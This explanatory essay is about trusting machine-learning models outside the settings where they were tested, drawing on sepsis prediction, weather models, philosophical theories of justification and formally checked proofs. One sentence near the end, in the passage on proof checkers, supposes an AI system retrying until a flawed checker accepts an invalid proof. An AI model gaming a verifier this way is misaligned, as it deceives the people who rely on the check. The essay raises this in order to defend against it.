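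In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. The probability that the model scored a patient with sepsis above a patient without it was 0.63, where chance is 0.5. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports that the company's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) and raised alerts for 6,971 patients, only about 12% of whom had sepsis.

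Differences between patients may not explain the whole gap. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. The company had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The two figures therefore measured how well the tool predicted somewhat different things.

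Later tests showed that the model's performance also depended on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the model, from slightly worse than chance to good. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital could know how common these conditions are among its own patients before installing the model.

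Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
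| Ranking of sick above healthy patients (0.5 is chance) | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score that catches 60% of sepsis patients | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and it ranked patients about as well as the company's own tests had suggested. The cut-offs transferred much less well from one site to another. Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its sepsis patients if it had used Emory's cut-off of 37. It could find its own cut-off only by using patients whose outcomes it knew.

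Every site had first adjusted the model to its own patients, so the results don't show how well it would work at a hospital that skipped this step. They also exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, who made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The labels count an infection as suspected only if a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert could affect the label by prompting those orders. Grote and colleagues call shifts caused by a model's use "performativity". The effect was probably small here, since recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to test the model locally. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

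### Other oceans and stronger storms

A new hospital may have different patients from the old one, or sicker ones. These two differences are hard to separate in the sepsis studies, but an experiment with weather models separated them. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained 25 versions of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the world's weather in six-hour steps.

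The researchers trained five versions on all the data from 1979 to 2015. For another five, they removed every sample that contained a strong tropical cyclone, roughly Category 3 or above. Five versions lacked only the strong cyclones of the western Pacific, and five lacked only those of the North Atlantic. For the last five, the researchers removed as much data as they had for the versions without any strong cyclones, but chose it at random from samples that contained none. They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

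The versions trained without strong cyclones couldn't forecast them. A cyclone's central pressure falls as it strengthens. The training data for these versions included nothing below 988 hectopascals in the tropics, and their forecasts barely went below 980, while the real storms all fell below 970. If a forecast started when the storm was already stronger than any in the training data, the models predicted that it would weaken. The versions trained with random samples removed did about as well as those trained on all the data, so having less data didn't cause the failure.

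The models transferred better between oceans. The versions trained without strong cyclones from one region forecast that every test storm there would intensify, and many of the predicted pressures were well below 970. They still did worse than the versions trained on all the data, though the results were similar for 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms. Apparently the models could apply what they had learned in one ocean to another, as long as the same physical process drove the storms. The training data for every version also included storms outside the tropics with very low pressure, but a different process drives those storms, and including them didn't help.

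The versions trained without strong cyclones scored as well as the others on ordinary weather. Anyone who judged them by their overall accuracy would not have known that they would fail on the most damaging storms.

Sun and colleagues tested a single design, and newer models forecast cyclones well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer models on 178 cyclones and found that those in operational use improved forecasts in several respects. Their advantage over a leading physics-based system was larger near cyclones than across the world as a whole. But this doesn't show whether they could forecast a storm stronger than any in their training data, which Sun and colleagues tested by removing the strong storms from that data.

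### Background knowledge and a small labelled sample

The cyclone results suggest that it is reasonable to apply old figures to a new place if the same process produces the cases in both places and the old data include cases as severe as the new ones. Hospital B can investigate both conditions without labels. Its staff can ask whether patients have portable X-rays for the same reasons as at A, and whether they are more seriously ill. They can also check that both hospitals define the disease the same way and prepare images with the same software, and they can X-ray the same test object on both hospitals' machines.

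Each check rules out some of the ways the changed world could come about. If all of them go well, 86% is a sensible estimate and 60% would be surprising. But the checks can't rule out a cause that nobody has thought of. And because of underspecification, we can't fully predict how this classifier will respond to B's images from what we know about the disease and the scanners. Results from other hospitals with many portable images would help, because they would show how accurate the same classifier was after a similar change.

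A few labelled images from B would let the staff tell the two worlds apart with little risk of error, which no number of unlabelled images could do. Suppose the staff choose 30 portable images at random and establish the right diagnosis for each, using CT scans where necessary. The classifier should be right about 25 of them in the stable world and about 15 in the changed world. If the staff conclude that they are in the stable world when it gets at least 21 right, and in the changed world otherwise, they will be mistaken only about 2% of the time in either world.

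Thirty images are too few for finer questions. The hospital would need about 250 to estimate an accuracy of around 80% to within five percentage points either way. It would also need more than thirty to produce prediction sets that are reliable for both sick and healthy patients. With Han and colleagues' procedure, a guarantee of 90% for each group, at 95% confidence, requires at least 42 labelled patients with the disease and 42 without it. If one patient in five is sick, the hospital would have to label about 210 randomly chosen patients to find 42 with the disease.

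A few labels can correct an accuracy estimate made from unlabelled images. Suppose the confidence method puts accuracy at 86% across all of B's images. The staff label 100 images at random, and on those the method predicts 87% while the classifier gets 79 of them right. The method is eight points too high, so the staff subtract eight points from 86% and get 78%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The correction works on average even if the confidence method is badly biased, because a random sample can be expected to have the same bias as the rest. If confidence is a good guide to which outputs are wrong, the result is also more precise than an estimate from the 100 labels alone. As *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) explains, the correction needs adjusting if the labelled cases have a different mix of inputs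 from the unlabelled ones.

Labels go out of date, as the software change at hospital C shows. But hospital B can compare each month's images with those from the month when it labelled its sample, without any new diagnoses. A sudden difference would be a good reason to label another 30 images, though it wouldn't prove that the classifier had become less accurate.

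## What to believe when reliability is unknown

Hospital B could find out roughly how accurate its classifier is by labelling 30 portable images. Suppose nobody has done so yet, and a doctor has a report from the classifier on the screen this morning. A sceptic can argue that the doctor isn't justified in believing it:

1. A belief based on the classifier's output is justified only if the process that produced it is reliable where the classifier is in use.
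2. Nobody at B can measure that reliability.
3. The doctor is therefore not justified in believing that the process is reliable.
4. Someone who isn't justified in believing that a process is reliable isn't justified in believing what it produces.
5. The doctor is therefore not justified in believing the output.

The second premise is true as long as B has no labels, because its unlabelled images are consistent with both the stable world and the changed one. The conclusion follows from steps 3 and 4 alone. Premise 1 mostly makes the argument more persuasive, because it is easy to infer "the belief isn't justified" from "the doctor can't tell whether the belief is justified", although only premise 4 supports that inference.

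### Whether the doctor needs a belief about the source

A simple reliabilist accepts premise 1 and rejects premise 4. As Beddor describes this theory, people don't need to know, or even have any reason to believe, that a process is reliable. If the standard is 80%, the doctor is justified if the classifier is right about 86% of B's images but not if it is right about 60%. Premise 4 also brings back the regress that Durán and Formanek couldn't end, since the belief that the classifier is reliable also comes from a process.

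Internalists accept premise 4, at least for instruments, and can stop the regress by exempting the senses and memory. The same demand leads them to call Norman's clairvoyant beliefs unjustified. Schmidt and Blatt arrive at something like premise 4 for a practical reason. They allow that reliability can justify a belief from the outside, but point out that actual users can't take that outside view. A theory meant to guide responsible people must therefore require reasons that those people can give.

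The reliabilist's reply is consistent, but it doesn't help the doctor decide, because nobody without labels can follow the advice "Believe the report if the classifier is reliable." Step 3 matters more to someone who has to make up their mind.

Step 3 follows from premise 2 only if nothing except measurement at B could justify a belief about B. That is far too strict, since people can be justified in thinking their thermometer works without having tested it. Suppose other researchers have tested this version of the classifier at 12 hospitals that mostly take portable images, and it met the 80% standard at 11 of them. Someone with no other information could estimate the chance that it meets the standard at B as (11 + 1)/(12 + 2), or about 86%.

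Duede is more cautious about inferring reliability from past success. In many fields, unusual cases are common enough that even a large test will miss many kinds of them. Duede also observes that nobody can count the failed attempts to train a reliable model. The results from the 12 hospitals may have a similar gap if other hospitals had bad results and stopped using the classifier without reporting them. These problems are reasons to look for more or better evidence, but that evidence need not be measured at B. Step 3 is false for a hospital that has results like those from the 12 hospitals and good grounds for thinking them complete. It is much more plausible for hospital B, which currently has only the test at A.

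### How a belief loses its justification

So far the sceptic has argued that the doctor never had enough justification, but the doctor could also have had it and then lost it. Evidence that takes justification away is called a defeater, and philosophers usually use John Pollock's terms for its two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false, such as a clear CT scan after the classifier has reported disease. An undercutting defeater is evidence against the source, such as a credible warning that the classifier reports disease whenever it sees a chest drain. The warning removes the reason for thinking that the patient is ill, without suggesting that the patient is healthy.

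A defeater can remove justification even if it is false. In an example from Beddor's *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* (2026), Art sees a blue sculpture at an exhibition. The curator tells him that it is a white sculpture under hidden blue lights, but Art ignores this and still believes that it is blue. The curator has confused it with another sculpture. Art's eyesight is excellent, the light is normal and his belief is true, so simple reliabilism implies that the belief is still justified, although most people would say that he should have listened to the curator.

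Goldman answered such cases with his clause about available processes. Believing the curator was a reliable process available to Art, because curators are usually right about their exhibits. If Art had used it, he would have given up his belief, so the clause counts that belief as defeated.

The clause needs a limit, because nearly everyone could investigate further. Goldman suggested excluding gathering new evidence and counting only such things as remembering evidence one already has and working out what it implies. Under this limit, the doctor at B doesn't lose justification merely because a CT scan was possible. But suppose the standard is 90% and the doctor once read hospital A's separate figures for portable images. Remembering the 83% figure would have led the doctor to give up the belief, so the belief is defeated. A colleague who never saw the figures has no such defeater. Durán's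 anti-defeat clause is stricter in this respect, since it also covers figures the colleague could look up.

Beddor gives two counterexamples to Goldman's clause. In one, a museum employee tells a visitor that a sculpture looks red only because of the lighting, and the curator immediately explains that the employee is thinking of another exhibit. The visitor should now be justified again in believing that the sculpture is red. But believing the employee is still a reliable process that the visitor could use, so the belief is still defeated under Goldman's clause.

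In the other example, Harry sees a tree in good light and believes it is there. He admires the philosopher Peter Unger, who was a sceptic in 1975, and is very good at predicting what the Unger of that time would have advised. If Harry thought about what Unger would say, he would stop believing that there is a tree, but he hasn't thought about it and has no reason to. The clause implies that his belief is unjustified, which is absurd. One could amend the clause to cover only processes that a person should have used, but the theory would then need an account of what people should do, which reliability was meant to supply.

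Beddor's newer account treats defeat as a failure to take all of one's evidence into account, and explains why that is a failure of reliability. It applies to degrees of confidence, whose accuracy can be scored as 1 minus the squared error. The reliability of a way of revising one's confidence is the average accuracy of the results across relevantly similar situations. In Beddor's illustration, it is raining in half of these situations, and the view from the window is right in 90% of them. Someone who ignores the window and stays 50% confident of rain scores 0.75, while someone who moves to 90% when it looks rainy and to 10% when it doesn't scores 0.91 on average.

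Beddor proves more generally that, among methods that always respond to the same evidence in the same way, the most reliable one starts from the actual frequencies in the relevant situations and updates on everything the person has learned, using the standard rule of probability. The proof assumes that people learn only truths and can tell what they have learned. Art didn't adjust his confidence at all after learning that the curator had contradicted him, so he either used a less reliable method than he could have or started from assumptions that were themselves less than fully reliable. The visitor who hears from two members of staff is no longer a problem, because the second statement is also part of the evidence.

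This clearly improves on Goldman's clause, but it depends on which situations count as relevantly similar. For the doctor at B, they might include every hospital that uses the classifier or only those with mostly portable images, and the frequencies would differ between the two sets.

### When the tests didn't cover the present cases

The doctor at B knows that hospital A's tests included none of B's patients. Is that enough to defeat the doctor's belief, or would there have to be some sign that the classifier does worse at B?

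One can argue that it is enough. The doctor believes the report because of the test at A, and that test supports the classifier only on cases like A's. Suppose a nurse weighs a patient, gets a reading of 170 kg, and then learns that the maker tested the scale only up to 120 kg. Nothing suggests that the scale goes wrong above 120 kg, but the nurse no longer has much reason to trust the reading, and that is enough for an undercutting defeater.

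The opposing argument is that every use of an instrument differs from its tests in some way. The date is later, and usually the people and the building are different too. If knowing about any such difference defeated a belief, nobody could justifiably believe any instrument, or perhaps even their own eyes in an unfamiliar city. On this view, knowing about a difference defeats the doctor's belief only if the doctor also has evidence that it makes the outputs less reliable, such as a run of outputs that CT scans contradict.

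Goldman's clause doesn't settle the matter. The doctor can reliably work out that nobody has tested the classifier at B. If they thought about this, a cautious doctor would drop the belief and an easygoing one would keep it. Under the clause, only the cautious doctor's belief is defeated, although both doctors have the same evidence. It seems wrong for a doctor to lose justification because they are disposed to take the problem seriously.

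Thinking in terms of total evidence gives a better answer. Let *q* be the probability, given what the doctor knows, that B is in the changed world, where the classifier is right about 60% of images, and not in the stable world, where it is right about 86%. Leaving aside whether the report is positive or negative, the doctor's confidence in it should be

0.86(1 − *q*) + 0.60*q* = 0.86 − 0.26*q*.

This stays above 80% as long as *q* is below about 23%. By an 80% standard, then, knowing that the tests were done elsewhere defeats the belief only if such moves go wrong often enough. Moving a thermometer to another ward hardly ever stops it working, but Rafferty and Rajan found that X-ray classifiers have a worse record. A doctor who knows of such results could reasonably put *q* above 23%, and would then have a defeater even without having seen an error at B.

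The doctor also has positive evidence that the classifier is less accurate at Hospital B, because a large share of B's images are portable and the classifier did worse on portable images in Hospital A's tests. If the standard is 90%, this evidence alone is a defeater. If it is 80%, the expected accuracy of 86% is good enough, and the doctor has to consider whether B's portable images are like A's.

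The doctor might also be reassured because nobody has complained about the classifier in a year. The more likely a bad classifier is to attract complaints, the stronger this evidence is. Suppose a good classifier never attracts any. If nine bad classifiers in ten would have led to a complaint by now, a year of silence multiplies the odds that this one is good by 10. If only one in ten would have, it multiplies them by about 1.1. Since wrong reports look just like right ones, the second case is probably closer to the truth.

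### Believing to a degree

The sceptical argument treats belief as all or nothing, but the doctor could instead be 78% confident in the report. Philosophers call such a degree of confidence a credence. Reliabilism judges a process by the share of its outputs that are true. As Tang explains in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, a credence of 60% isn't in general true or false, so reliabilism as it stands doesn't apply to a process that produces only credences.

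One could measure a process's reliability by how close its credences are to the truth, scoring each credence by its squared error. Jeff Dunn and Tang object that middling credences would then never come from a highly reliable process. If exactly 60% of the claims are true, someone who always says 60% averages 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. But sometimes a middling credence like 60% is right, as in Tang's example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of someone who dimly sees the outline of what may be a horse.

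Dunn prefers to measure calibration. A process is well calibrated if 60% of the claims to which it assigns a probability of 60% are true, and likewise for other probabilities. But Goldman had already pointed out that someone who happens to be right about 70% of things could become perfectly calibrated by being 70% confident in all of them, with no good reason for that confidence. Dunn replies that we should also look at how the process would do in nearby possible situations, where a coincidental match would disappear.

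Tang objects that a calibrated process can ignore relevant evidence. In the stable world at hospital B, a doctor who is 86% confident in every output is perfectly calibrated, but should be 98% confident about standard images and 83% about portable ones. Tang therefore requires a credence to be based on some ground, and to be close to the objective probability that the claim is true given that ground.

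Richard Pettigrew later argued that if the calibration theory takes account of a person's evidence, it agrees with a version of Tang's about which credences are justified. In *What is justified credence?* (2018), he also objects that neither theory explains why anyone should care about justification, because neither connects it to anything valuable. The objection has some force against the calibration theory, since the doctor who says 86% every time is well calibrated but helps patients less than one who considers the kind of image. In *Reliability, Accessibility, and Justified Credence*, Zhao (2022) adds that Tang's theory doesn't properly explain how one credence can be more justified than another. Zhao also holds that a person's own perspective can defeat the justification for a credence, so a doctor whose 83% was exactly right could lose that justification by having good reason to think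 the figure wrong.

In *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, Ferrario (2024) applies Tang's theory to beliefs about AI systems themselves. Ferrario distinguishes how trustworthy a system actually is from how trustworthy its users take it to be, and both can change over time. A user's credence that the system is trustworthy is justified if and only if it comes from an assessment process that tends to make perceived trustworthiness match actual trustworthiness.

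Staff at hospital A could assess the classifier by scoring it on newly labelled images every month, which would keep their credences close to the truth. Staff at B can so far only read A's report, a method that works only at hospitals that resemble A. The sceptic can therefore repeat the argument about this method of assessment, because its reliability at B is also unmeasured. But there can be evidence about a method of assessment from its use elsewhere. If hospitals have often estimated accuracy by reweighting old results and then checked the estimates against labels, the results of those checks are evidence about the method, even though none of them tested this classifier at B.

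A credence that was well calibrated at one hospital can stop being so at another. Suppose the classifier gives a probability of disease with each image, and 120 of hospital A's images get a probability of 80%:

| Images that get a probability of 80% | Number at A | With the disease | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Portable | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| All | 120 | 96 | 80% |

At A the 80% is exactly right on average. To predict what happens at B, we can use the same weights as before, 0.25 for standard images and 4 for portable ones. The 120 images then count as 20 standard images, 18 with the disease, and 160 portable ones, 96 with the disease. Altogether 114 out of 180 have it, or 63%. A doctor at B who was 80% confident would be overconfident, even though the classifier works just as well on each kind of image as it does at A.

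A change in how common the disease is can do the same thing. If one patient in five has the disease, an image that makes it 80% likely multiplies the odds by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1. The classifier will still give 80% for an identical image at a hospital where one patient in twenty has the disease. But the odds there start at 1:19, so the true probability is 16/35, or 46%. Doctors who know both rates can correct the figure, but without labels they may not know how common the disease is among their own patients.

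By holding a partial belief, the doctor at B can still give the sceptic a reasonable answer. If the doctor thinks there is a 30% chance of being in the changed world, the right confidence in a report is about 78%. This may be too low for outright belief, but it is well above 50%, so the doctor shouldn't ignore the report. New evidence would also change the doctor's confidence more than that of someone who had measured an accuracy of 78% on thousands of B's images. If the staff at B labelled 30 portable images and the classifier got 25 right, the doctor's confidence would rise to 86%. With only 15 right, it would fall to 60%. Neither result would much change the confidence of the person who had tested thousands.

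The sceptic can ask where the 30% comes from. If the doctor made it up, the 78% has little support. If the 30% is based on how classifiers have performed at other hospitals, it is a rough estimate with some evidence behind it. An internalist can then call the resulting credence justified, and a reliabilist can too if the rate at those hospitals is close to the rate among hospitals like B.

### Outputs that people can check

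A model's reliability hardly matters when people can check the output itself. Duede even calls opacity epistemically irrelevant in such cases.

A polynomial map takes a few numbers and returns the same number of new ones, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant describes how much the map stretches space near each point. According to the Jacobian conjecture, a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can always be reversed, so two different inputs can never give the same output. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that came out of work by the company's model Claude Fable. It sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the three numbers

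(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

The determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes about a page of algebra to confirm. The rest is arithmetic. The input (0, 0, −1/4) gives the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2. The first coordinate of the output is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are again 0. Two inputs give the same output, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions, and therefore in more than three, though it is still open in two.

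In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calls checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification". But he thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it, because more than a thousand coefficients of the determinant have to cancel.

Asking a model about the result was less reliable than doing the arithmetic. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that a couple of days after the discovery, a blogger asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before someone found a counterexample. Claude wrongly replied that no counterexample existed and that the problem was still open.

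The formula for a judge's approval shows why the source matters so little here. Suppose that only one in a million of a model's proposed counterexamples is right, and that a check passes every right one but only one in a billion wrong ones. The odds that a proposal is right start at about one to a million, and passing the check multiplies them by a billion, to about 1,000 to 1. For a reliabilist, the relevant process is now believing whatever passes the check, which is very reliable even though the model isn't. The model's success rate matters more when the check is weaker. If the check passed one in a million wrong proposals, a proposal that passed would have only about an even chance of being right.

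Most mathematical results are much harder to check by hand. Mathematicians can instead write a proof in the language of a proof assistant, a program that checks every step against fixed rules of logic. The part that does the checking is called the kernel. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports a check of Alpöge's map in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Others published checks in Lean, another proof assistant, on the day of the announcement.

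A user of such a proof doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it, but does have to trust two other things. One is the formal statement. Lean's reference manual explains that Lean can establish that somebody has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they meant to prove. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a version of a problem by Paul Erdős within hours. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao's explanation that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. The proof was correct, but it solved an easier problem than the one people had in mind. In an online discussion of the result, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that anyone who cared about Erdős's problems should first confirm that the statement was right.

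A proof checker can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI. Lean accepted it, and so did Nanoda, a separately written checker, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*. The disproof was invalid and depended on a bug in Lean's kernel. The developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a report of the bug, as skybrian quotes from Lean's own account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

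Lean's release note (2026) explains that Kumar had used an unrelated bug in Nanoda at the same time. Two checkers with different faults will rarely both pass the same honest mistake, but they offer less protection against someone who looks for a proof that gets past both, or against an AI system that keeps trying until a checker accepts something. The manual therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. It recommends a tool that compares the proved statement with a trusted copy, runs the proof where it can't interfere with the rest of the computer, and checks it with several kernels.

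With these precautions, we only have to assume that the logic is sound, the tool works, no single bug affects all the kernels, and people have read the statement correctly. None of these assumptions is about how often the AI system is right. Checking the Jacobian counterexample requires even fewer assumptions, since anyone who doubts the software can do the algebra on paper.

A doctor has no such check on a medical prognosis when choosing a treatment. If a model predicts that a patient will probably survive for five years, no one can confirm the prediction until those years have passed. The treatment may also change the outcome. A patient whom the model classified as high-risk may survive because the doctor acted on the warning, and the correct warning will then look like a mistake in the records.

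Weather forecasts also come with no proof, but they can be checked within days, so forecasters can build up a long record while conditions are still similar. A hospital that waits five years to check a prognosis will probably have a different model, different patients and different treatments by then.

An X-ray diagnosis falls in between. The doctor at B can order a CT scan and have a good answer the same day, whatever the classifier's accuracy. But a scan takes more time and money than reading the X-ray did, and exposes the patient to more radiation. If the hospital scanned everyone, it wouldn't need the classifier. If it scans only the patients the classifier flags, the doctors can check each positive result, but they still have to rely on the classifier for the patients it doesn't flag.
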